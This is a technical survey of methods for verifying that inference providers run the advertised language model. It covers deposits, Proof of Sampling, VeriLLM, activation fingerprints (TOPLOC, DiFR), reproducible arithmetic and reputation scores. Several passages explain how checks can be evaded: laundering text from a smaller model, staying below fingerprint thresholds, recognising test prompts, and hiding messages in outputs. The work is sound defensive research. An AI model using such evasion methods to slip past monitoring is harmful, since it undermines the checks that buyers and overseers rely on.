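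### What false alarms cost

Large deposits also put honest providers at risk, because a false alarm can cost them the deposit. A network that runs 10,000 checks a day with a 0.1% false-alarm rate wrongly flags about ten honest answers a day. If 1% of all answers are false, the checks also catch about 100 real cases, so most accusations are right. If only 0.01% are false, the checks catch about one real case a day alongside the ten false alarms.

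False alarms change the deposit formula, because an honest provider now risks its stake too. If $a$ is the false-alarm rate, honesty pays better than cheating only when

$$S \ge \frac{g}{q(d-a)}.$$

With $a$ = 0.1% the correction is negligible, but an honest provider loses $qaS$ per answer on average. That is about a ten-thousandth of a cent for the 12.5-cent deposit and ten dollars for the million-dollar deposit, on a request that sells for 0.14 cents. A network can't deter saboteurs simply by raising deposits unless its test almost never fails an honest answer.

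A network can protect honest providers by penalizing a provider only after several failures. Suppose it runs 100 checks per round and slashes a provider that fails at least three. With the 0.1% false-alarm rate, an honest provider reaches three failures in about 1.5 of every 10,000 rounds. Given a perfect test, a provider that substitutes a tenth of its answers stays below three failures in only 0.2% of rounds. However, a saboteur who gives a single false answer goes unpunished under this rule, even when a check finds it.

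The calculation also assumes that false alarms are independent. They may not be, because an honest provider with a bad memory chip could fail three checks in a row. Alves and colleagues found during testing that faulty memory made honest runs disagree, and they now require operators to turn on error correction.

### Proof of Sampling

*Proof of Sampling* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) combines random checks and deposits in a protocol for networks of strangers. The network picks a node at random to compute an answer. With probability $p$, it also picks one or more validators, which compute the answer independently without seeing the first result. If all the results match, the network accepts the answer and pays every node that computed it. If they don't, an arbitration process decides who was honest, and every dishonest node loses a deposit $S$.

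The version for AI inference uses one validator, and the user compares a hash of the validator's output with a hash of the first node's. If the hashes differ, the whole network votes, and a result needs two thirds of the votes to be accepted. The user gets a discount for taking part in a check, and compensation if the check exposes cheating.

Zhang and Wang prove that honesty by everyone is the protocol's only Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing their own choice alone, and a pure strategy is one that doesn't involve choosing at random. Let $C$ be the cost of computing an answer and $R$ the fee. An honest node earns $R - C$. A node that returns something worthless without computing it earns $(1-p)R - pS$ on average. Honesty pays more if $p > C/(R+S)$. If the node's partners control a fraction $r$ of the network,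 the validator may be one of them, and the condition becomes

$$p > \frac{C}{(1-r)(R+S)}.$$

With a fee of $1.2C$, a deposit of $150C$ and a tenth of the network colluding, the required check rate is 0.735%. Zhang and Wang trust this equilibrium enough to let users rely on an answer before its check finishes.

The small figure holds only if a cheat can gain nothing beyond the fee. The paper's more general theorem allows for a larger gain. If someone offers the node a bribe of $100C$ for a false answer, the required check rate is about 45%. A bribe of $1{,}000C$ raises it to about 97%, so the network recomputes nearly everything.

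The proof also assumes that two nodes that are not colluding give matching answers only if both are honest. This is doubtful for language models. Zhang and Wang give both nodes the same random seed and make their arithmetic exactly repeatable, so that honest answers match. But then two nodes that independently substitute the same 8B model to save money will also match. If most nodes did this, an honest node would disagree with them and could lose the vote and its deposit.

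Networks that compare nodes with their peers have the same weakness. *Trust, but verify* (Yuan, Snewin and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for the Gaia network, where groups of nodes are supposed to run the same model. Validators repeatedly question every node in a group and flag those whose answers stand out. Flagged nodes can lose rewards and, in serious cases, their stakes. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs most nodes to be honest.

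### The verifier's dilemma

A checker also has a reason to cheat. If deposits deter providers from cheating, a checker that approves every answer without re-running it will nearly always be right, and it avoids the work of checking. Once checkers stop checking, providers can cheat again. Researchers call this the verifier's dilemma.

Zhang and Wang calculate where it leads in a system that relies on volunteers to find fraud. Let a checker earn a net reward $W$ for finding fraud and lose $C$ if it checks an honest answer. It has no preference between checking and not checking when the share of fraudulent answers is

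$$x = \frac{C}{W + C}.$$

A provider, in turn, is indifferent between honesty and fraud when checkers examine a share $C/(R+S)$ of its answers. With $W = 100C$ and the same fee and deposit as before, the system settles at about 1% fraud and 0.7% checking. Undetected fraud then affects 0.98% of answers, so a user who sends 50 requests a day receives an undetected fraudulent answer about once every two days.

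The deposit doesn't appear in the formula for $x$. Doubling it would roughly halve the amount of checking but leave the amount of fraud unchanged. To reduce fraud in such a system, the network has to make checking cheaper or pay more for each catch.

A protocol can also decide when to check, instead of leaving that to the validator. Proof of Sampling does this, and it pays the validator for computing an answer whether or not the validator finds fraud. A validator that skipped the computation would have to guess what the first node returned.

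Another remedy is to plant errors: the network deliberately sends checkers some false answers, pays them for each one they find and fines them for each one they miss. If a fraction $h$ of a checker's tasks contain a planted error, the checker is better off checking than not checking when $h$ times the sum of the reward and the fine exceeds the cost of a check. With one planted error in 100 tasks, the reward and fine together must be more than 100 times that cost.

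Sarmenta's tasks with known results work similarly, but he describes how they fail when workers search for a secret key. The right reply is almost always "not found", so a worker who does nothing and gives that reply looks honest. Only a task known to contain a key would expose that worker. The master has few such tasks, and a clever worker learns to recognize them when they are repeated. Planted errors are easier to produce for language models, since the network can run any prompt through the 8B model and label the answer as the 70B model's.

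None of this helps if the provider and the checker work together. If colluders hold a fraction $r$ of the network and the network draws $k$ checkers at random, all $k$ checkers are colluders with probability $r^k$. With a tenth of the network colluding, that is 10% for one checker and 0.1% for three. The provider must not be able to influence the draw. Deposits matter here too, because without them one person could register a thousand machines under different names and hold most of the network.

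### VeriLLM's checks on checkers

*VeriLLM* tries to handle lazy checkers, colluding checkers and honest rounding differences in one protocol. It divides a model into segments of consecutive layers, each held by a group of nodes, and every node posts a stake. A scheduler assigns roles using a verifiable random function, which produces a random number and a proof that the scheduler did not choose it. Each request then goes through the following steps.

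1. In each group, one node runs its segment and passes its hidden states, the internal values that leave its last layer, to the next group. It commits to these values with a Merkle tree and signs the root.
2. When the answer is complete, several verifiers in each group recompute their segment in a single prefill pass.
3. Each verifier posts the root of its own Merkle tree on a blockchain. Only then does the scheduler send it the provider's values.
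4. The verifier compares the two sets of values and commits to a verdict, which stays hidden until the others have committed too.
5. The scheduler draws random positions in the hidden states. Each verifier reveals its verdict and its values at those positions, and a program on the blockchain compares them with the provider's.

A verifier that skips the computation has to commit to made-up values before it learns which positions the scheduler drew, so it can't replace them afterward. If a fraction $\alpha$ of its values are wrong, it passes $n$ samples with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. With half its values wrong, it has about a 0.1% chance of passing ten samples.

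*VeriLLM* also uses the same message format for checks and live work, so a node that receives a prefill task can't tell whether it is a check. This works only if the scheduler withholds the proof of its random draw until the node has finished, because anyone can work out the nodes' roles from the proof. It also protects only the prefill phase, since a node that goes on to decode an answer token by token knows that it is serving a customer.

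### What the checks cost and miss

*VeriLLM* reports a verification overhead of about 1% of inference, but its measurements are higher. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer, inference took 1,278 milliseconds. The verifiers' prefill added 33 milliseconds and the blockchain steps added 15, together 3.8% of the inference time. Relaying and signing messages added another 46 milliseconds.

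These are waiting times. Several verifiers work at once, so the total machine time is greater. In the H100 example, with its batched decoding, three verifiers would need about 225 milliseconds of machine time to check a request that took 240 milliseconds to serve. There are also blockchain fees, which *VeriLLM* measured at 0.32 cents per request on Optimism, a low-cost network built on Ethereum. That is more than twice what the buyer in the running example pays for the inference.

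*VeriLLM* costs more than sampling, but it assigns verifiers to every request, so a provider that uses the wrong model for a single answer can't count on escaping detection. At the thresholds its designers chose, the test caught 99.85% of attacks and wrongly failed 1.9% of honest runs. That false-alarm rate is nineteen times the one in the example above, and it would make large deposits very risky for honest nodes.

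A single altered word is harder to catch. If the provider computes everything after it correctly, the hidden states will be correct for the altered text, as they are in laundering, and only a test of the word choice can expose the change. The main protocol runs this test at the last token, and an appendix describes running it at several positions, but a saboteur's altered word could easily fall between the tested positions.

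### What one honest verifier can do

In some places *VeriLLM* assumes that a majority of all the verifiers in the network are honest, and in others that each request gets at least one honest verifier. The second assumption has to hold every time verifiers are drawn. If a tenth of the network is corrupt and each request gets three verifiers, all three will be corrupt in about 1,000 of the running example's million requests. Six verifiers would cut that to about one, but checking would then take nearly twice as much machine time as serving. If 40% of the network were corrupt, it would take 16 verifiers to do as well.

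The honest verifier must also be able to overrule the others. *VeriLLM* decides by majority, so two corrupt verifiers can outvote an honest one and approve a false answer, and the provider has no reason to object to a verdict in its favour. The honest verifier can submit a cryptographic proof of the error, which takes a lot of computation for a large model, or call for a second, larger group of verifiers. *VeriLLM*'s appendix gives verifiers this right, but its main description of disputes mentions only the provider.

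A second group is reliable only if most of the network is honest, so the weaker assumption still depends on the stronger one unless the verifier has the resources for the proof. The group must be larger when the honest majority is smaller. By *VeriLLM*'s formula, a group that is right 99% of the time needs about 26 verifiers if 80% of the network is honest, and about 230 if 60% is.

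## Telling rounding differences from cheating

Two honest machines that run the same model on the same prompt often get slightly different numbers, and sometimes different words. Anyone who checks an answer by re-running it therefore needs a rule for when two runs match. The simplest rule is to require identical results, but the checker must then control the arithmetic to remove these differences. Alternatively, the checker can measure the differences and tolerate those of a normal size.

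### Why honest machines disagree

Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. The same happens with the next two numbers, so the total is 100. If it adds in pairs instead, it gets 100 from the first pair and 0.8 from the second, and rounds their sum to 101. The exact answer is 101.2. BF16, a common 16-bit format for language models, keeps eight binary digits, which is less precise than three decimal digits.

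GPUs, the chips that run most language models, add up long lists of numbers in parallel. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a sum of four numbers to show how the order of addition can depend on other customers' requests. If the GPU has only one list to add, its software splits the list between two processors, which compute (a + b) + (c + d). If it has four lists, the software gives each processor whole lists to add from left to right. A buyer's request can therefore produce different numbers depending on how many other requests are in the batch. In Cankaya's experiments, the number of other requests affected the results, but their content did not.

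Results also depend on the type of GPU. The software often chooses different kernels (programs for a single operation, such as multiplying two matrices) on different GPUs. The GPUs' matrix units also round in ways that Nvidia does not document and that vary between generations, as Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*.

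These small differences can change the text. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and under greedy decoding the machine picks the token with the highest score. Two machines can pick different tokens when the gap between the top two logits is smaller than the change rounding makes to it. Cooper and colleagues measured the gap and the change on three models with up to eight billion parameters. In BF16, moving to another type of GPU typically changed the gap by about 0.06, and at about 1% of positions the gap was below 0.1. An answer has hundreds of positions, so most answers contain some near-ties. Across three types of GPU, between 31% and 100% of the test problems produced different text on at least one pair of GPU types, depending on the model and the benchmark. Even on a single GPU, changes in batching altered up to 25% of the answers.

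Once two runs differ in one token, the model is continuing a different text in each. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B, once individually and once in batches. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and hardly any matched after it. Comparing hashes of finished answers, as Proof of Sampling does, would therefore fail many honest nodes unless they all used exactly repeatable arithmetic. The prefill check avoids this problem because the checker scores each token as a continuation of the provider's text and never generates its own.

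Some mismatches come from the prompt rather than from rounding. The standard prompt format for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, and Cooper and colleagues found that the date alone caused runs on different days to give mismatched outputs for up to 37.6% of prompts.

### Making every machine add in the same order

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepOps, a library that fixes the order of additions. In a matrix multiplication, the GPU can compute the entries of the result in any order or all at once, but RepOps always adds up the products for each entry from first to last. Any GPU that follows the standard rules for 32-bit arithmetic then produces the same bits.

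On Nvidia's A100, RepOps added 58% to the inference time of a one-billion-parameter Llama and 98% to that of Llama 3.1 8B. On the older T4, it added 218% for the smaller model. These figures are relative to ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Providers usually serve models with 16 bits or fewer, so the slowdown relative to commercial service would be larger. RepOps also works only on a single GPU. The 70B model would need 280 gigabytes in 32 bits, so it would not fit on the largest GPU in these tests, which had 80.

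Cooper and colleagues' system, ReproFuse, reduces the overhead. It stores the weights in 16 bits, expands them to 32 only inside the processor, and chooses the order of additions based only on the matrix sizes. In their tests, the linear layers, which do most of a model's arithmetic, gave bit-identical results on the A100, L40S and H100. The text was identical in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the twelfth, the output for one problem differed because of the attention step, which ReproFuse doesn't control.

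ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, an earlier method that also calculates in 32 bits but doesn't fix the order of operations. LayerCast reduced disagreement to about half a percent of problems or less, but did not eliminate it. Cooper and colleagues explain that making the arithmetic ten times more precise changes about a tenth as many tokens, so only exact agreement eliminates the changes entirely.

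Much of the work in 2026 aimed for the weaker guarantee that a server gives the same result whatever else is in the batch. Batch-invariant kernels do this by adding numbers in the same order at every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab, which proposed them in 2025, reported a slowdown of about 20%, but others have measured much larger losses. In a test by Gond and colleagues, SGLang, a popular serving program, produced 931 tokens a second when running 11 requests together. When one of the 11 needed repeatable output, all of them had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell by 56% to 415. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek reports only minimal overhead for the kernels it wrote for its V4 model, so some of the slowdown may come from kernels that nobody has optimized yet.

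CoRun, built by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the fast kernels and pads every decoding batch to the same size, so the order of additions never changes. One decoding step took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with CoRun. LLM-42 generates tokens normally, replays them in fixed-size groups before releasing them, and restarts from the first mismatch. More than half of requests never need a restart.

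Some serving software is less repeatable than its labels suggest. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular serving program. Three of the four configurations gave identical logits in every test on Llama 3.1 8B, but all four produced mismatches in every category on the smaller Gemma 3 4B. One category matters especially to a checker because it compares logits from decoding with logits from a prefill pass over the same text. In one SGLang configuration, only 3 of 384 such pairs matched.

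Qin and colleagues' program, Vosti, produced matching outputs in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also used software tools to prove that batching, scheduling and caching cannot change its results. Vosti is faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes but slower than SGLang's deterministic ones. The proof covers only repeatability, so a provider could still use such a program to serve the wrong model.

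All of these guarantees hold only while the rest of the system stays the same. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee excludes changes of hardware, kernel version, number format and the way a model is split across GPUs. *BlockLock* (2026), which describes another repeatable system, counts each type of GPU as a separate deployment with its own guarantee. Even with RepOps or ReproFuse, which work across GPU types, everyone has to run the same kernels. A network of strangers would have to freeze its software, and an honest provider that installed an update too early could look like a cheat. A company that checks its own servers can keep its system unchanged much more easily.

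Integer arithmetic can remove some rounding differences, because adding whole numbers involves no rounding. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, studied two kernels for models with 8-bit integer weights. Their outputs still differed, because each kernel multiplies the integer sum by scale factors at the end and rounds the result. When Chen rebuilt the models with scale factors that were all powers of two, both kernels produced the same text on all eight test prompts at each of three model sizes, up to 14 billion parameters. The models' ability to predict text changed by less than half a percent. Chen ran everything on one GPU, so the result does not cover differences between GPU types.

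### Recording the conditions of a run

A provider could also keep its normal software and record the conditions that determine its rounding. Cankaya found that unmodified vLLM gave bit-identical results whenever the GPU model, software versions, number format, division of the model across GPUs and batch size were the same. Of these conditions, only the batch size changes while a server is running, so the provider needs to record one extra integer for each pass through the model. Some kernels for integer-quantized models were exceptions, because their parallel processors add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

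Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor, so a checker wouldn't need to own the same GPU as the provider. Most tests covered single blocks of a four-billion-parameter model, but the program also reproduced one complete pass.

Exact replay is demanding because the checker has to copy the original conditions. Cankaya found that prefill and decoding round differently, so to get identical bits, a checker generally has to replay the decoding as well. In the H100 example, that would take at least 240 milliseconds of machine time per request, compared with about 75 for a prefill check. The provider also has to disclose its setup, though the checker may be able to infer some of it. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the serving program, the attention software and the GPU from prompts and answers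 alone. A customer could use the same technique to check whether a provider uses the hardware it advertises.

### TOPLOC: comparing the largest internal values

Because honest runs differ, *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses features that rounding hardly affects. These come from the model's activations, the internal values it computes on the way to its answer. The provider sends a compact summary of the activations, called an activation fingerprint, and the checker compares it with its own run.

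1. The last layer produces a list of numbers for each token, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Once every 32 tokens, the provider selects the 128 largest.
2. It treats each selected number as a point, with its position in the list as $x$ and its value as $y$, and finds the polynomial that passes through all 128 points. The polynomial's 128 coefficients are the fingerprint.
3. The checker runs the prompt and the answer through a prefill pass and finds its own 128 largest numbers for the same token.
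4. It evaluates the provider's polynomial at its own positions and compares the results with its own values.

For example, suppose the provider selects two numbers, 10 at position 3 and 16 at position 5. The line through these points is $y = 3x + 1$, so the provider sends 3 and 1. A checker that selects the same positions gets back 10 and 16. If the checker's second-largest number is at position 6 instead, the line gives 19, which the checker compares with its own value at that position. The real method does this with whole numbers and remainders, so the encoding adds no rounding errors.

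Ong and colleagues use the largest numbers because rounding errors are proportionally larger in small ones, which are often left over when large numbers cancel out. A computer stores a number as in scientific notation, with an exponent for its size and a mantissa for its digits. In 2,000 test queries, the exponents agreed 99.5% of the time for the 128 largest numbers and 91.5% of the time for all 4,096.

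Each coefficient takes two bytes, and the complete fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens. In the running example, that is about 8 kilobytes per answer and 8 gigabytes a month. Storing all of the 70B model's last-layer values for the same answers would take about 16 terabytes.

For BF16, the checker rejects a fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also compares the mantissas of the numbers whose exponents agree, and rejects the fingerprint if they differ by a mean of more than 10 units or a median of more than 8. The table shows how many exponents differed in Ong and colleagues' tests.

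| What the checker compared | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model on A100 and RTX 4090 GPUs | At most 20 |
| Same model with different attention software | At most 28 |
| Same model, with a hidden instruction added to the prompt | At least 67 |
| Different models, including the 8B Llama in place of the 70B | At least 125 |

The tests produced no errors of either kind. They also distinguished 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic when the checker used 32 bits. The margin between 16 and 8 bits was small, and Ong and colleagues think the method might distinguish them reliably only when the provider and the checker have the same setup. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that a single threshold for all models is too coarse to detect quantization. When they fitted a threshold to each model, the same fingerprints revealed 4-bit weights within a few tokens.

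*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using TOPLOC to check text that untrusted machines generated for training a reasoning model. The machines earned rewards only for batches that passed. The paper reports that checking was up to 100 times faster than generation. This probably refers to elapsed time, where the gap is much larger than in machine time. In the H100 example, an answer takes about 13 seconds to generate and under a tenth of a second to check.

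### DiFR: replaying the choice of words

An activation fingerprint describes the model's calculations but not how the provider picked each word from the resulting scores. Karvonen and colleagues check this choice with Token-DiFR, which needs no fingerprint at all. The buyer and the provider agree on a random seed, a number that determines all the random draws. Many serving programs sample by adding random noise to each logit and picking the token with the highest total. If $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $g_i$ its noise and $T$ the temperature, the total is

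$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i.$$

The checker gets the logits from a prefill pass, recreates the noise from the seed and finds the token $\hat{t}$ that it would have picked. If the provider returned token $t^*$, its score is

$$\delta = z_{\hat{t}} - z_{t^*}.$$

Suppose the temperature is 1, "fox" has a logit of 2.0 and noise of 0.1, and "dog" has a logit of 1.5 and noise of 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the provider should return "dog", which would score zero. If it returns "fox", the score is 0.3, the gap between the two totals. Rounding can cause a mismatch when two totals are almost equal, but it rarely causes a high score. On Llama 3.1 8B, only about one in 1,000 honestly generated tokens scored above 0.15. A token scores infinity if the checker's sampling settings would have excluded it. The checker caps very high scores and averages over many tokens.

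The check needs many tokens because even a provider with the wrong setup usually produces the right token. With Llama 3.1 8B, the checker picked the same token as an honest provider 99% of the time. The match rate was still 92% when the provider used 4-bit weights and 76% when it used the wrong seed, because many tokens are almost certain regardless of the randomness in sampling.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models, with about a million tokens for each setup. The table shows their results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three because its honest runs varied most between GPU types. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the test separates honest from dishonest batches perfectly. The values are calculated using only thresholds that flag fewer than 1% of honest batches.

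| What the provider did wrong | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used a different seed | 0.998 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Used 4-bit weights | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stored the KV cache in 8 bits | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Set the temperature to 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In practice, a check for 4-bit weights should probably use several answers. A single 1,000-token answer seems long enough, but the researchers built each batch from randomly chosen tokens, and the tokens of one answer may be less varied.

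The averaged score also misses some sampling errors. In one simulated bug, the provider picked one token in a hundred at random from the model's top two choices. Averaging didn't reveal this on Qwen3-30B-A3B, even with 10,000 tokens, but a score that counted only the most extreme mismatches did. Token-DiFR's average also missed the temperature change, but cross-entropy, the average surprisal of the returned tokens, detected it. Cross-entropy needs no seed, but it takes five to ten times as many samples to detect some deviations, such as quantization, and a dishonest provider can defeat it. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using several scores together.

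Their other variant, Activation-DiFR, uses fingerprints and doesn't require a shared sampling seed. The provider multiplies its list of activations $a$ by a random matrix $P$, which shrinks thousands of numbers to a few, and sends the result. The checker does the same with its own activations $\hat{a}$, using the same matrix, and measures the distance

$$d = \lVert Pa - P\hat{a} \rVert_2.$$

Random matrices of this kind roughly preserve distances, so lists that are far apart stay far apart after shrinking. The method gives evidence even when both machines pick the same token, so it needs far fewer tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, four tokens were enough to identify 4-bit weights perfectly, and 16 nearly always revealed an 8-bit cache. At equal accuracy, the fingerprints were 25% to 75% smaller than TOPLOC's.

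### An audit of five Llama services

Token-DiFR needs no seed at temperature zero, because the provider should always return the token with the highest logit. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used Token-DiFR at this setting to test five commercial services that sold Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each service 2,000 prompts, collected about 500,000 tokens from each, and compared each service's average score with the average scores of their own copies of the model at different precisions.

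Groq scored between the 16-bit copy and the one with an 8-bit cache, which fits its advertised precision of close to 16 bits. Silicon Flow, which advertised 8-bit precision, scored about the same as the 8-bit copy. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format with a different built-in instruction. This probably explains much of the difference, so the researchers did not conclude that those two were serving a worse model. A similar test today might give different results. A provider that recognized temperature-zero requests as tests could also treat them differently from normal traffic.

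Choosing the reference is partly a matter of judgment, even when the provider is honest. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on a different serving program, the honest results differed from the reference about as much as results from an 8-bit cache did. They left that program out of their main set of honest runs because including it would have made real changes harder to detect. A buyer could reasonably include it, but the provider needs to know the buyer's choice in advance.

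### SVIP: a test with a secret

TOPLOC and DiFR both require the checker to run the full model. SVIP, which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces that run with a much smaller computation. As Ong and colleagues describe it, a trusted party trains a small extra model to turn the large model's final activations into a label that depends on the prompt, which the buyer can then check. The calculation also uses a regularly changing secret to make it harder for a provider to learn to produce correct labels for activations it never computed.

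Ong and colleagues put SVIP's checking time at 5.6 milliseconds and TOPLOC's at 81 milliseconds. They report that SVIP wrongly fails 4.4% of honest runs and misses 3% of dishonest ones. SVIP also requires training a new small model for each large one and keeping the secret safe, and a provider might obtain the secret by signing up as a customer.

### What a matching fingerprint leaves open

A fingerprint shows that the activations match the text, but not that the model generated the text. Karvonen and colleagues describe it as proof that someone could reconstruct the activations from the text. The text could come from any source, so laundering works against methods that check only activations. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this gap in TOPLOC and say that closing it requires checking the sampling.

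In the H100 example, laundering would save a provider more than half the machine time. The provider needs only a prefill pass of the advertised model, which takes about 75 milliseconds, and writing the answer with the 8B model might take another 30, compared with 240 for honest service. Karvonen and colleagues underestimate this saving when they argue that a provider gains little from laundering because it still has to run the advertised model. Token-DiFR makes laundering much harder, because the returned words must also match the seed. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with fingerprints for critical uses.

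Token-DiFR requires the provider to accept a seed from the buyer and disclose exactly how it turns random numbers into tokens. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test it on services that use a small model to draft tokens for the large one. They outline a version for that case, in which the provider also records whether the large model accepted, replaced or added each token.

All of these methods except SVIP also need a checker that has the model's weights and the full prompt, so customers of closed models can't run them, as Song notes. The maker of a closed model can use DiFR to look for faults in its own service, but its customers would have to trust either the maker's report or an outside auditor who can see the weights and the customers' prompts.

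### Room below the threshold

A provider can make any change whose effects stay below the threshold. TOPLOC sets its threshold at 38 mismatches. The worst honest run had 28, and the subtlest prompt change that Ong and colleagues tried had 67. They expect that smaller changes, such as light retraining or a slightly different instruction, would be much harder to detect. *TensorCommitments* (2026) also criticizes TOPLOC's fixed thresholds as open to forgery. A treaty inspector has the further worry that a provider could hide messages in its outputs while staying below the threshold.

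A stricter threshold doesn't always help. Chen injected faults into the 8-bit calculations of a small Qwen model and ran a set of standard checks. The checks that allowed a tolerance never caught four of the five faults in the final scaling and rounding stage. Each of these faults changed a result by at most one rounding step, and a checker has to allow at least that much because honest kernels can differ by one step. With the power-of-two scale factors, honest kernels have to agree exactly, so the checker can require an exact match.

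Ong and colleagues warn that a malicious buyer could make an honest provider fail a check by searching for prompts that produce unusually large rounding errors. This risk is more serious if providers lose a deposit when they fail.

A saboteur who changes a single word is still hard to catch. With a shared seed, the change shows up as a mismatch, but honest runs also contain mismatches. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests of Llama 3.1 8B, the checker's settings would have excluded about 4 in every 10,000 tokens from an honest provider with the same type of GPU. At that rate, about a third of honest 1,000-token answers contain at least one excluded token, which gets an infinite score, so a single such token doesn't prove cheating. A plausible substitute word might score much lower and go unnoticed. A bit-exact replay would catch either change, since honest runs would match on every token, but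 the checker would have to replay that particular answer.

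## Reputation: what a record of good work is worth

A network can turn the results of its past checks on each provider into a reputation score and use it to decide how closely to watch that provider. It may give providers with high scores more work and fewer checks, and remove those with low scores.

### Sarmenta's credibility system

Sarmenta designed a system that combines voting and spot-checking through a score called credibility. A result's credibility is the estimated probability that it is correct, given the evidence so far. Workers also have a credibility, which is the estimated probability that the results they return are correct. The master computer accepts a result only when its credibility reaches a set threshold. If the threshold is 99.9% and the estimates are accurate, no more than 0.1% of accepted results are wrong on average.

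The master begins by assuming an upper limit $f$ on the share of saboteurs. If $f$ is 20%, a newcomer has a credibility of 80%. After a worker has passed $k$ spot-checks, its credibility is

$$1 - \frac{f}{k}$$

if saboteurs can return under new names after a ban. Sarmenta reasons that a worker who has survived $k$ checks probably gives a bad result no more than about once in $k$ tasks. If bans last, the credibility is higher, at $1 - f/((1-f)ke)$.

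A result starts with the credibility of the worker who returned it and becomes more credible if other workers return the same result. A newcomer's odds of being right are 4 to 1, and the odds of independent workers multiply when they agree. Five newcomers who agree have odds of 1,024 to 1, just enough for the 99.9% threshold. The table applies the formula for temporary bans.

| Checks passed by each worker | Credibility of one worker | Matching results needed for 99.9% |
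|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 5 |
| 3 | 93.3% | 3 |
| 20 | 99% | 2 |
| 200 | 99.9% | 1 |

At a 10% check rate, a worker must complete about 2,000 tasks to pass 200 checks. After that, the master can accept its results without having another worker repeat the tasks.

When workers disagree, the master compares the evidence for each result. In one of Sarmenta's examples, a worker that has passed 6 checks and another that has passed 125 return the same result, while a third that has passed 3 returns a different one. The shared result has a credibility of 99.92%, so the master accepts it. If two workers that have each passed 6 checks disagree, both results have a credibility of about 49%, and the master gives the task to another worker.

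Once a vote reaches the threshold, the master can also treat it as a spot-check of everyone who took part. In simulations with 20% saboteurs and no lasting bans, adding these checks reduced the slowdown needed for an error rate of one in a million from about 3.5-fold to 2.5-fold. Using ordinary majority votes this way would be risky, because saboteurs could outvote honest workers and get them removed.

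The formulas assume that a saboteur cheats at a constant rate. A worker that passes 200 checks and then falsifies everything still has a credibility of 99.9% when it starts cheating. Sarmenta suggests giving less credibility to results that arrive later in a batch, when a saboteur has already built up its record. Multiplying the odds is also valid only if workers make mistakes independently, and they don't when several providers substitute the same 8B model.

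### Checking proven machines less often

*BOINC* (2019) describes a simpler rule, used by the volunteer-computing platform of the same name. BOINC can check a job by running it on two unrelated computers and comparing the results, but this at least doubles the total work. With adaptive replication, the server counts how many jobs in a row each computer has got right in these comparisons. Once the count passes a threshold, the server sends only some of that computer's jobs to a second machine, and the probability of a second run falls toward zero as the count rises. The total work is then only slightly more than running each job once.

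BOINC keeps a separate count for each version of an application, because some computers are reliable for jobs on the main processor but not on the GPU. An inference network would have a similar reason to keep separate records for each AI model and GPU type.

According to *BOINC*, checking volunteers less often once they have a record of good work can keep errors rare, even when some volunteers are malicious. Paid providers have more to gain from cheating, so checking them almost never is riskier. If 0.1% of answers are checked, a trusted provider could deliver about 1,000 false ones, on average, before a check exposed it.

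### PlanetServe's anonymous tests

*PlanetServe* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a reputation system for language models. Organizations that lend servers to a shared network earn the right to run their own models on it. For example, lending five servers for 30 days earns the use of 30 similar servers for five days. Each organization has one reputation score for all its servers and can deploy a model only if that score is high enough. A committee of verifiers, run by known institutions such as university research teams, maintains the scores.

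The committee sends each server test prompts through the same anonymous relay system that customers use. The system splits each prompt into pieces and sends them through other users' computers, so the server can't identify a test by its sender. Each server gets different questions, so servers can't share answers. A server could still recognize a test by its content. In one of Fang and colleagues' sample workloads, prompts average about 11,000 tokens, so a short question would stand out.

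To score an answer, a verifier runs it through its own copy of the model and finds the probability $p_i$ that the model gives to each of the $n$ tokens. The score is the inverse of the perplexity, a standard measure of how unexpected a text is to a model:

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PPL}} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i\right).$$

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities. A three-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 scores about 0.65. The committee averages the scores from each round of tests, called an epoch, to get $C(T)$, and updates the server's reputation:

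$$R(T) = 0.4\,R(T-1) + 0.6\,C(T).$$

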